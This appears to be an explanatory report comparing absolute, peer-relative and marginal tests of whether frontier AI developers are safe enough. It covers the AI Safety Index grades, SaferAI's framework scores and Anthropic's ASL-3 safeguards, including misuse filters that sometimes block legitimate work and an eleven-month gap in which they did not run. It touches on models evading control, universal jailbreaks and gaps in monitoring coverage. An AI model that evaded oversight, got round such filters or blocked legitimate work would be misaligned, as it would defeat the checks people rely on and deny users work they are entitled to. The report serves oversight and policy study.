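# How safe is safe enough for a given AI capability: absolute standards and comparison with peers

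## Two ways of judging whether an AI developer is safe enough

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. One way to judge whether such a company is safe enough is to compare its precautions with those of other developers. The other is to ask whether its precautions are strong enough for what its models can do, regardless of what other developers do. A developer can have the best precautions in the industry and still not meet the second standard.

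The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law on AI transparency, defines the term more precisely. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers, whose revenues together with those of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must publish a policy on catastrophic risk. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, but a company knows how much it has used.

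### Catastrophic harms and safety frameworks

The harms at issue are very large. California's legislators set the threshold at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. They listed three ways a model might lead to such harm. It might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Without meaningful human oversight, it might carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user, which researchers call loss of control. Another danger, not on California's list, is runaway automation of AI research, in which models take over the work of building their successors and capabilities grow faster than people can test them.

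Many leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The first appeared in September 2023, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counts thirteen because it also includes Shanghai AI Lab.

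*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes two components that these policies share. First, the company sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which it would be too dangerous to continue developing or releasing a model without further safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Second, the company commits to having safeguards in place once a model reaches a threshold, or to holding back further work if they fall short. This is called an if-then commitment. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, monitoring of use, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

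A capability threshold is a proxy for risk, which safety engineers in older industries express as the severity of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is trying to cause it. Two companies with equally capable models can therefore run quite different risks.

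### Three tests

Let c be a model's capability and m the safeguards around it. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards. Residual risk, R(c, m), is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, defined here as the chance per year of a specified kind of catastrophe. It rises with capability and falls with better safeguards.

Under the absolute test, a developer is safe enough if its residual risk is at or below a tolerance T:

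R(c, m) ≤ T

T is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given harm may be. The formula doesn't include other developers, so their practices don't affect the result. A company that passed last year can fail this year with the same safeguards if its AI has become more capable.

The peer-relative test sets safeguards against safeguards. If m_j stands for the safeguards of rival j, a developer passes when

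m ≥ m_j for every rival j

where "≥" means "at least as good as". Only the leader can pass this strict version, so in practice a judge may put the industry average or current best practice in place of "every rival". Neither capability nor tolerance enters into it. If every company's models become more dangerous in the same year, the result stays as it was.

The marginal test concerns ecosystem risk, the total risk E from all developers' models together. A developer passes if its own model raises that total by no more than a small amount ε:

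E(with the developer) − E(without it) ≤ ε

This formula is about risk, like the absolute one, but the verdict can depend on what rivals have already released. (The baseline can also be a world without modern AI, and developers are inconsistent about which one they mean, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.)

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Developers A, B and C have equally capable models, and their safeguards block 90, 95 and 99 percent of harmful uses, respectively. Without safeguards, each model would carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe a year, and the risk falls in proportion to the share of harmful uses blocked. A's safeguards therefore reduce its risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, and B's and C's risks are lower. The tolerance for each developer is 1 in 10,000 a year, so all three pass.

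A new generation of models then raises the unmitigated risk to 1 in 10, while the safeguards still block the same shares.

| Developer | Harmful uses blocked | Residual risk, first generation | Residual risk, second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 10,000 (passes) | 1 in 100 (fails) |
| B | 95% | 1 in 20,000 (passes) | 1 in 200 (fails) |
| C | 99% | 1 in 100,000 (passes) | 1 in 1,000 (fails) |

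The ranking is unchanged, with C first, B second and A third, but all three developers now fail the absolute test. Even C exceeds the tolerance tenfold. To pass, a developer would have to block a share b of harmful uses such that 1/10 × (1 − b) ≤ 1/10,000, so b must be at least 99.9 percent. C now blocks 99 percent, so it would have to reduce the harmful uses it lets through from one in 100 to one in 1,000.

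The marginal test also needs an assumption about how the risks combine. If they add up, C contributes its own 1 in 1,000, and with ε set equal to T the marginal test gives the same results as the absolute test. The results can differ when harms overlap. Suppose that everyone who could get past C's safeguards could also get past A's, and would go to A if C did not exist. Ecosystem risk is then 1 in 100 with or without C, so C adds nothing and passes. C would still add nothing if it weakened its safeguards to A's level. A would then pass too, because removing A would leave C in its place. Every developer would now satisfy the marginal test, with the total risk at a hundred times the tolerance.

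One reader of *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, imagined three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and only a 10 percent chance of making it safe by then. The first to build it decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 86.4 percent with two developers and 89.28 percent with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The reader's calculation corrects the post's assumption that each developer would account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. But it also makes the marginal test look worse, because a newcomer can pass more easily when the existing risk is higher.

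### What each test is good for

Comparing developers takes much less knowledge than applying an absolute standard. A judge can rank A, B and C from their published policies and test results without any idea how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose the true unmitigated risk of the first generation had been 1 in 100 and everyone had believed it to be 1 in 1,000. The ranking would still hold, but the absolute verdicts on A and B would be wrong, because both would have been over the limit.

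Ranking also encourages companies to compete on safety. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may help a company win customers, partnerships and staff, and public scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) let outsiders see which companies have earned one. This pressure is useful even where nobody can agree on how much risk to tolerate, though it only pushes companies to be as safe as the safest of their peers.

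In some settings, "as good as the others" is a reasonable rule for safety. European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a rule guarantees only as much protection as existing systems provide. Ziosi and colleagues observe that mature industries mostly judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, while AI developers use baselines that shift and differ between companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparison with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

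The marginal test suits the narrower decision of whether one more release would make matters worse. Williams and colleagues think the test is sensible in general, and they explain that it is easier to apply than an absolute measure. Catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context, and have little data on them, but one can often still tell whether a model gives an attacker more help than some baseline does. However, they object to using competitors' models as that baseline.

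An absolute standard, unlike a comparison with peers, requires a tolerable level of risk and a way to measure the actual risk. Nuclear and aviation regulators have numerical tolerances. AI developers often have neither a tolerance nor a measurement, even when they describe their standards in absolute terms. For example, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft commits to reducing residual risk to "an acceptable level" but provides no risk modelling for any kind of harm to show that its safeguards would achieve this. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what is already available, including models whose weights anyone can download, so its standard is partly marginal despite its absolute wording. This mixture is common enough that a company's description of its standard is a poor guide to which test it applies.

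### Four questions for any standard

Checking a claim that a developer is safe enough requires knowing who sets the required level of safety, what unit it is measured in, what evidence is used, and what happens if the developer falls short.

Developers set the required level of safety for most frontier models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves "how much protection is enough". It proposes a common hazard scale, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, with federal agencies naming the safeguards for each level. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking the US Senate to have government, not AI companies, set binding standards. Developers know their own models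 best, which is a fair reason to give them a large part in the work, but because they also bear the cost of a strict level, there is a case against letting them make the final decision.

The unit used for a limit matters. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion specify the size of a harm but not its probability, so they do not by themselves define a tolerable level of risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, which combines size and probability. A percentage can also mislead. If a filter stops 99 percent of single attempts, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The invented example avoids this problem only because it counts whole harmful uses rather than single attempts. It also matters whether a limit applies to each company or to all of them together.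 In the example's first generation, each developer passed, but if their risks add up, the total was 1.6 in 10,000, which would have exceeded a shared limit of 1 in 10,000.

Developers have begun to set themselves higher standards of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would form a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, so it may reassure people more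 than it should.

Failure may lead to more safeguards, a delay, a halt or the recall of a model already in use. Developers also differ in how they treat a capability threshold. Some treat it as a point at which to stop, others as a point at which to add the next set of protections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds at which a company "may" pause release or development until its safeguards are sufficient, which leaves the choice to the company when it has the most to lose by stopping. Caputo and colleagues propose that companies set their response to each level of risk in advance.

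## How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A+ to F. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, and it released this fourth edition in July 2026. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale that runs up to 4.3). On existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a D+.

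### From evidence to grades

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment (6 indicators), which covers the tests companies have actually run on their main models
- current harms (9), including safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4)
- existential safety (4), including research on keeping AI under control and monitoring of models inside the company
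- governance and accountability (4), mostly protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing (10), including incident reporting and lobbying on AI safety laws

The 2026 edition uses evidence from up to June 3 of that year. Most of it is public, but the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom publish, such as their ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

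Seven outside experts then assign the grades, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Reviewers grade only the domains they know well and decide how much each indicator counts within them. Alibaba Cloud's results show how much this discretion matters. Its model had the highest score of any company on one of the four safety benchmarks, Stanford's HELM Safety, with 0.98 out of 1, but the reviewers gave the company a C- for current harms. The model did much worse than Anthropic's on a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, and the reviewers also had privacy, incidents and military use to consider.

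Each letter corresponds to a number on the American grade-point scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Judging by the published figures, it appears to round the result down to a letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, counts as a C+ (2.3) even though it is closer to a B- (2.7). The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

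### The 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
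| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, partly because it alone publishes both the standing instructions it gives its model and a full description of how the model should behave. In existential safety, the reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy", but placed them above the rest for their research and support of outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

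Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall grade. A D+ is worth at least 1.3 points and less than 1.7, so replacing Anthropic's D+ with a zero would lower its overall score by at most 0.28, to about 2.38, and its overall grade would still be a C+. If the institute used each company's lowest domain grade instead of the average, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F.

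The leaders also shared some gaps. According to the reviewers, no company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm, on the model under review. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed anything about that timing, so OpenAI's rivals may have done no better.

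### Whether the bar rises with capability

The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers to grade against "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings", so all nine companies could pass or all could fail. For existential safety, a B requires a strong strategy with technical methods "likely to prevent catastrophic risks", while a D means the plans are vague or incomplete.

Comparison with peers still affects the grades in two ways. First, an A for risk assessment requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the state of the art depends on what other developers and researchers do. Second, the institute prefers indicators that distinguish companies. The Summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* listed five criteria for choosing indicators, the first being that they reveal "substantive differences in companies' investments and priorities". Other criteria included favouring measures in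 operation over promises and having enough public evidence to judge them. In 2026 the institute again concentrated on areas where it could identify meaningful differences.

That is a sensible way to compare companies, but it can leave a gap in an absolute assessment. The institute has less reason to include a precaution that every company neglects, or that every company keeps secret, because it doesn't distinguish one company from another. For instance, the institute considers investment in protecting model weights from theft critical, but leaves it out because companies rarely disclose it.

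None of the 37 indicators measures how capable a company's models are. Capability mainly affects which companies the institute includes, since it picks them largely from a public leaderboard. The published grading scales do not require specific safeguards for specific capabilities. Some of the criteria are indirectly stricter for stronger models. For example, a C for current harms requires that serious harms be "mostly controlled", and a filter that achieves this for a weak model may not do so for a strong one. But reviewers have to make this adjustment themselves, and readers can't see whether they did.

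The choice of models raises a similar problem. For risk assessment, the institute looked at one main model per company. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.7, although the company already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The institute describes Mythos as able to find thousands of unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment therefore reflects how it tested the weaker model.

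### Grades since 2024

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), seven experts graded six companies in six domains. Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and xAI a D-, according to a summary by the United Nations University. The institute published two more editions in 2025, and the Winter 2025 edition was the last before the current one.

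| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Anthropic, overall | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI, overall | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind, overall | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Best existential safety grade | D | D | D+ |

Anthropic's score varied by no more than 0.03 points over a year, while its models became much more dangerous if misused. Besides the security flaws that Mythos found, the institute notes that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend a related model, Fable 5, within days of its public release in June 2026. If Anthropic's safeguards had stayed at their 2025 level, its residual risk would have risen while its grade stayed the same.

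The grades don't show that this happened. Reviewers may instead have expected more of Anthropic in each edition, in which case it had to improve its safeguards to keep its C+. Readers could tell these two explanations apart if each edition stated what the newest models could do and which safeguards those abilities called for.

Grades within domains also changed while the overall score stayed steady. From Summer 2025 to Summer 2026, Anthropic's governance grade fell from A- to B. Its safety framework grade rose from C to B-, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

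Small changes in the scores mean little. OpenAI lost 0.03 points between the last two editions, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. In that time, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use. Either the panel changes or the new indicators could easily move an average by that much.

### Scoring safety frameworks against fixed criteria

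Other researchers have focused on grading only companies' written policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not apply them to any company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

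A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 percent on one it covers moderately well, and 100 percent on one where it meets the highest possible standard, with four other possible scores in between. Firm promises score higher than wording such as "we may consider". Each criterion has a weight that reflects its importance, and the criteria fall into four groups that count equally. The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI had 33 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8 percent.

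The researchers also worked out how an imaginary company would score if it copied the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. If s_jk is company j's score on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1, then

company j's score = Σ_k w_k s_jk

peer ceiling = Σ_k w_k max_j s_jk

Suppose one company scores 90 percent on outside audits and 10 percent on emergency drills, while another has the opposite scores. With equal weights, each averages 50 percent, but a company that copied the stronger part of each policy would score 90 percent, which is the peer ceiling. For the twelve real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54 percent.

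| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would pass even the strictest comparison with its peers, but it would get only a little more than half of the available marks. On some criteria, even the highest scores were very low. No company scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate, and any absolute test requires them to state this.

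The researchers suggest that gaps in governance and gaps in risk analysis have different causes. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits, so an AI company with poor governance could adopt practices that already exist. In risk analysis, companies may need methods that nobody has invented yet. If this is right, pressure to match the leaders could improve governance a lot but would help less with risk analysis, where companies would soon run out of examples to follow.

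The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work, so the 54 percent figure doesn't measure how safe a company would be. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers call their criteria aspirational, and they apply the same criteria to every company, whatever its models can do.

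Two absolute scales can also give very different impressions of the same company. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while SaferAI gave it 34 percent. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the panel graded a policy from April 2026 and SaferAI scored one from May 2025. But the two assessments had much in common, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own panel assigned the grades. The standard required for a top score therefore matters as much as whether the scale is absolute.

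### Arguments about scorecards

The Future of Life Institute says in its summary of the 2026 index that the index is meant to make safety practices "visible and comparable", so that companies feel pressure to meet higher standards. There is some evidence that this works. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, but it gave the institute details of its internal one in the survey. In Summer 2025 the institute advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done, and a public version was available by February 2026. The Winter 2025 edition urged Meta to answer the survey and test its models more thoroughly. Meta did both, published a fuller framework, and rose from sixth place to fourth.

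The grades may not have caused these changes. California's new law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report safety concerns, deadlines under European law were approaching, and Meta had reshuffled its leadership. Pressure also did not work on xAI, which answered the survey in Winter 2025 but ignored it in 2026, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

Scorecards can be useful even if companies don't care about their reputations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that one company's commitment to a measure is evidence against claims that the measure is impractical. For example, G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual outside audits of its compliance, which makes it harder for larger companies to call such audits unrealistic. (The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.) This argument is limited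 because a company with less capable models may find strict promises easier to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers regarded as leading in capability.

A common worry about scorecards is that people will take first place to mean safe enough. One of the institute's own reviewers warned of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when, for the largest risks, the differences between them are marginal. Letter grades offer some protection because they convey much more than rank alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had come first but "received only a C+ overall".

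The institute doesn't state which grade would be good enough. For existential safety, its scale suggests a B, the lowest grade whose description includes a strategy likely to prevent catastrophe. If that were the pass mark, all nine companies would fall well short. Publishing a pass mark for each domain would make it harder for a company to present a high rank as proof of safety.

Some indicators are also only loosely connected to risk. Under information sharing, the institute considers whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that call and still take excellent precautions. Chinese companies may also lose marks for publishing few voluntary policies, though developers in China rely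 more on government rules. The institute has tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain.

A more serious objection is that scorecards reward good documents. SaferAI's researchers concede that a careful company with a brief policy could score below a careless one with a detailed policy. They report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework had promised to share test results. A draft of that framework had contained specific capability thresholds, including cyber thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded in July 2025. The final version, published the following month, omitted the thresholds.

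This problem affects the institute's index less, because the index also covers tests companies have run and harms that have already happened. But much of that evidence comes from the companies, and the institute says it has to assume their official reports are true.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a scorecard that gives lower grades for vague promises helps show which policies a regulator could enforce. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less, which counteracts the pressure from the scorecard. Neither the fines nor the grades show whether a company's safeguards work. Finding that out would take independent auditors with access to the company's internal records and test data.

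## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2025

Scorecards mostly rely on reviewers to expect more of a company as its models become more capable. Anthropic tried to write that expectation into its own rules. In September 2023 it published the industry's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by what they can do and requires stronger precautions at each higher level.

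### How an if-then commitment works

The policy is a series of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind them. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons, and it has five steps:

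1. **Threat model.** The developer describes how the harm would come about. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model that could advise as well as an expert would give the knowledge to anyone who had the wish.
2. **Capability threshold.** Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist experience. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
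3. **Evaluation.** The ideal experiment would give such people the model and compare them with a control group. Nobody can run it, because the successful participants would have made weapons. Developers use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless organism or, most often, questions about biology.
4. **Required safeguards.** Above the threshold, the developer may release the model only where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them.
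5. **Pause.** If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer does not release or even store such a model. In practice, it has to stop training before the model gets that far.

The promise is appealing partly because people can agree on it while disagreeing about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect such AI soon will expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever come can expect the promise to require little more than some testing. The promise also gives a company's security and safety teams a deadline.

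In the notation used earlier, where c is capability and m the safeguards, the rule is

if c ≥ c\*, then m ≥ m\*, or work stops

where c\* is the threshold and m\* the required safeguards. Rivals don't appear in the rule, so it is an absolute standard. But the tolerance T doesn't appear either. The rule keeps residual risk within the tolerance only if the developer has chosen c\* and m\* well. A model just below the threshold has to be tolerable with ordinary safeguards, and a model above it has to be tolerable with m\* all the way up to the next threshold.

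### The first policy and its levels

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as harm directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at the second level.

| Level | Models it covers | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless ones, such as a chess program | None |
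| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to copy itself and act alone | Security that most non-state attackers can't defeat, automated detection of misuse, expert attempts to break the safeguards |
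| ASL-4 and up | To be defined before training an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what its security measures could handle. To avoid overshooting, it planned to test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so if a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of D, the tests should trigger at D/6. A model just below that threshold at one test could reach at most 4 × D/6, or two-thirds of D, by the next, so the next test should trigger before the model becomes dangerous. This works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power and the tests trigger where they should.

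The policy also ruled out judging safety by comparison with peers. Anthropic measured how much risk a model added beyond search engines and textbooks, and left other companies' language models out of that baseline to avoid what it called a "race to the bottom". Rivals' release of dangerous models would not make Anthropic's own acceptable, except under an emergency clause about reckless actors.

Anthropic based the levels loosely on the US government's four biosafety levels. These match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles, from an open bench for harmless microbes to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits for viruses such as Ebola. The two systems share the central idea that more dangerous material calls for stronger containment, regardless of what other laboratories do.

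The analogy with biosafety levels is weaker in other respects. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it", and it expected to need levels beyond the fourth. A laboratory also usually knows which virus it has, but a developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. Laboratories try to contain the organism, whereas an AI company sells access to its model and so needs a second set of precautions for customers. Finally, Anthropic wrote its own levels, while the biosafety levels were written by the government.

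### Claude Opus 4 reaches the third level

By 2025 Anthropic had a more specific threshold for weapons, called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Unlike Karnofsky's version, this wording does not specify a probability of success, so someone has to judge how much help is significant.

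Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company made that judgement. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released earlier in the year, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not that model needed them. Claude Opus 4 then clearly outperformed its predecessor, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

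Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it never established this. It reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 at the same time.

Anthropic's policy at the time required this caution. To keep a model at its existing level, the company had to make an affirmative case that the threshold was "sufficiently far away". Doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold was therefore enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. But the new filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work.

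The filters are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block harmful material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also names chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that repeatedly get past a model's defences. Experts had told Anthropic that making a weapon takes a long time and many steps, so an attacker would need repeated help, and a single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, matters much less.

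Anthropic supplemented the filters with slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a plan to patch new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Vetted customers with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit would make a thief take a long time to copy them and so be easier to catch. Another control requires a second person to approve any employee's access. Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its staff on security, and it reported 5.2 percent.

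### Which insiders the security standard covers

Anthropic narrowed the security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders and insiders compromised by a state. Insiders count as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so the standard excludes the people best placed to steal the weights.

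Anthropic says it excludes states that specifically target it, including through insiders, because the model should not add meaningfully to the harm they can already do. That is plausible for a government with its own weapons programme. It doesn't justify excluding an employee who steals the weights for money and sells them to a terrorist group, and the standard includes no separate reason for that case. Anthropic promised better protection against insiders at higher levels, and its two-person rule already makes theft by a lone employee harder.

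*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month, accused the company of weakening its promises just as a model triggered ASL-3. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi says the February 2026 rewrite of the policy covers insiders again.

### Eleven months without filters

From their launch in May 2025 until April 2026, the ASL-3 biological-weapon filters did not run on any of the conversations Anthropic pays outside contractors to have with its models. The contractors rate the models' answers, and Anthropic uses the ratings in training. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report in August 2026, and the figures here come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*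 (2026).

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the logging, so monitoring could not catch what the filters missed. Engineers call the use of several protective layers defence in depth. If two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks, together they miss only 1 percent, provided their failures are independent, which they are not when one setting can disable both.

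The vendors that hired the contractors were responsible for vetting them, but many had no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic concluded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that nothing terrible happened, provided Sonnet 5 flagged the right conversations.

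The gap shows why an installed safeguard is weak proof of safety. If a filter covers a share k of harmful attempts and blocks a share b of the attempts it covers, then a share 1 − kb gets through. A filter that blocks 99 percent of the attempts it covers lets 1 percent through if it covers them all, but about 2 percent if just 1 percent of attempts come by a route it doesn't cover. Rewards for jailbreaks help a company estimate b, but it can learn k only by checking live traffic on every route to the model.

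Anthropic had not checked this route. In May 2025 it wrote that it believed its measures met the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk as very low without considering the contractors' platforms. The company has since changed that rating to low and concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

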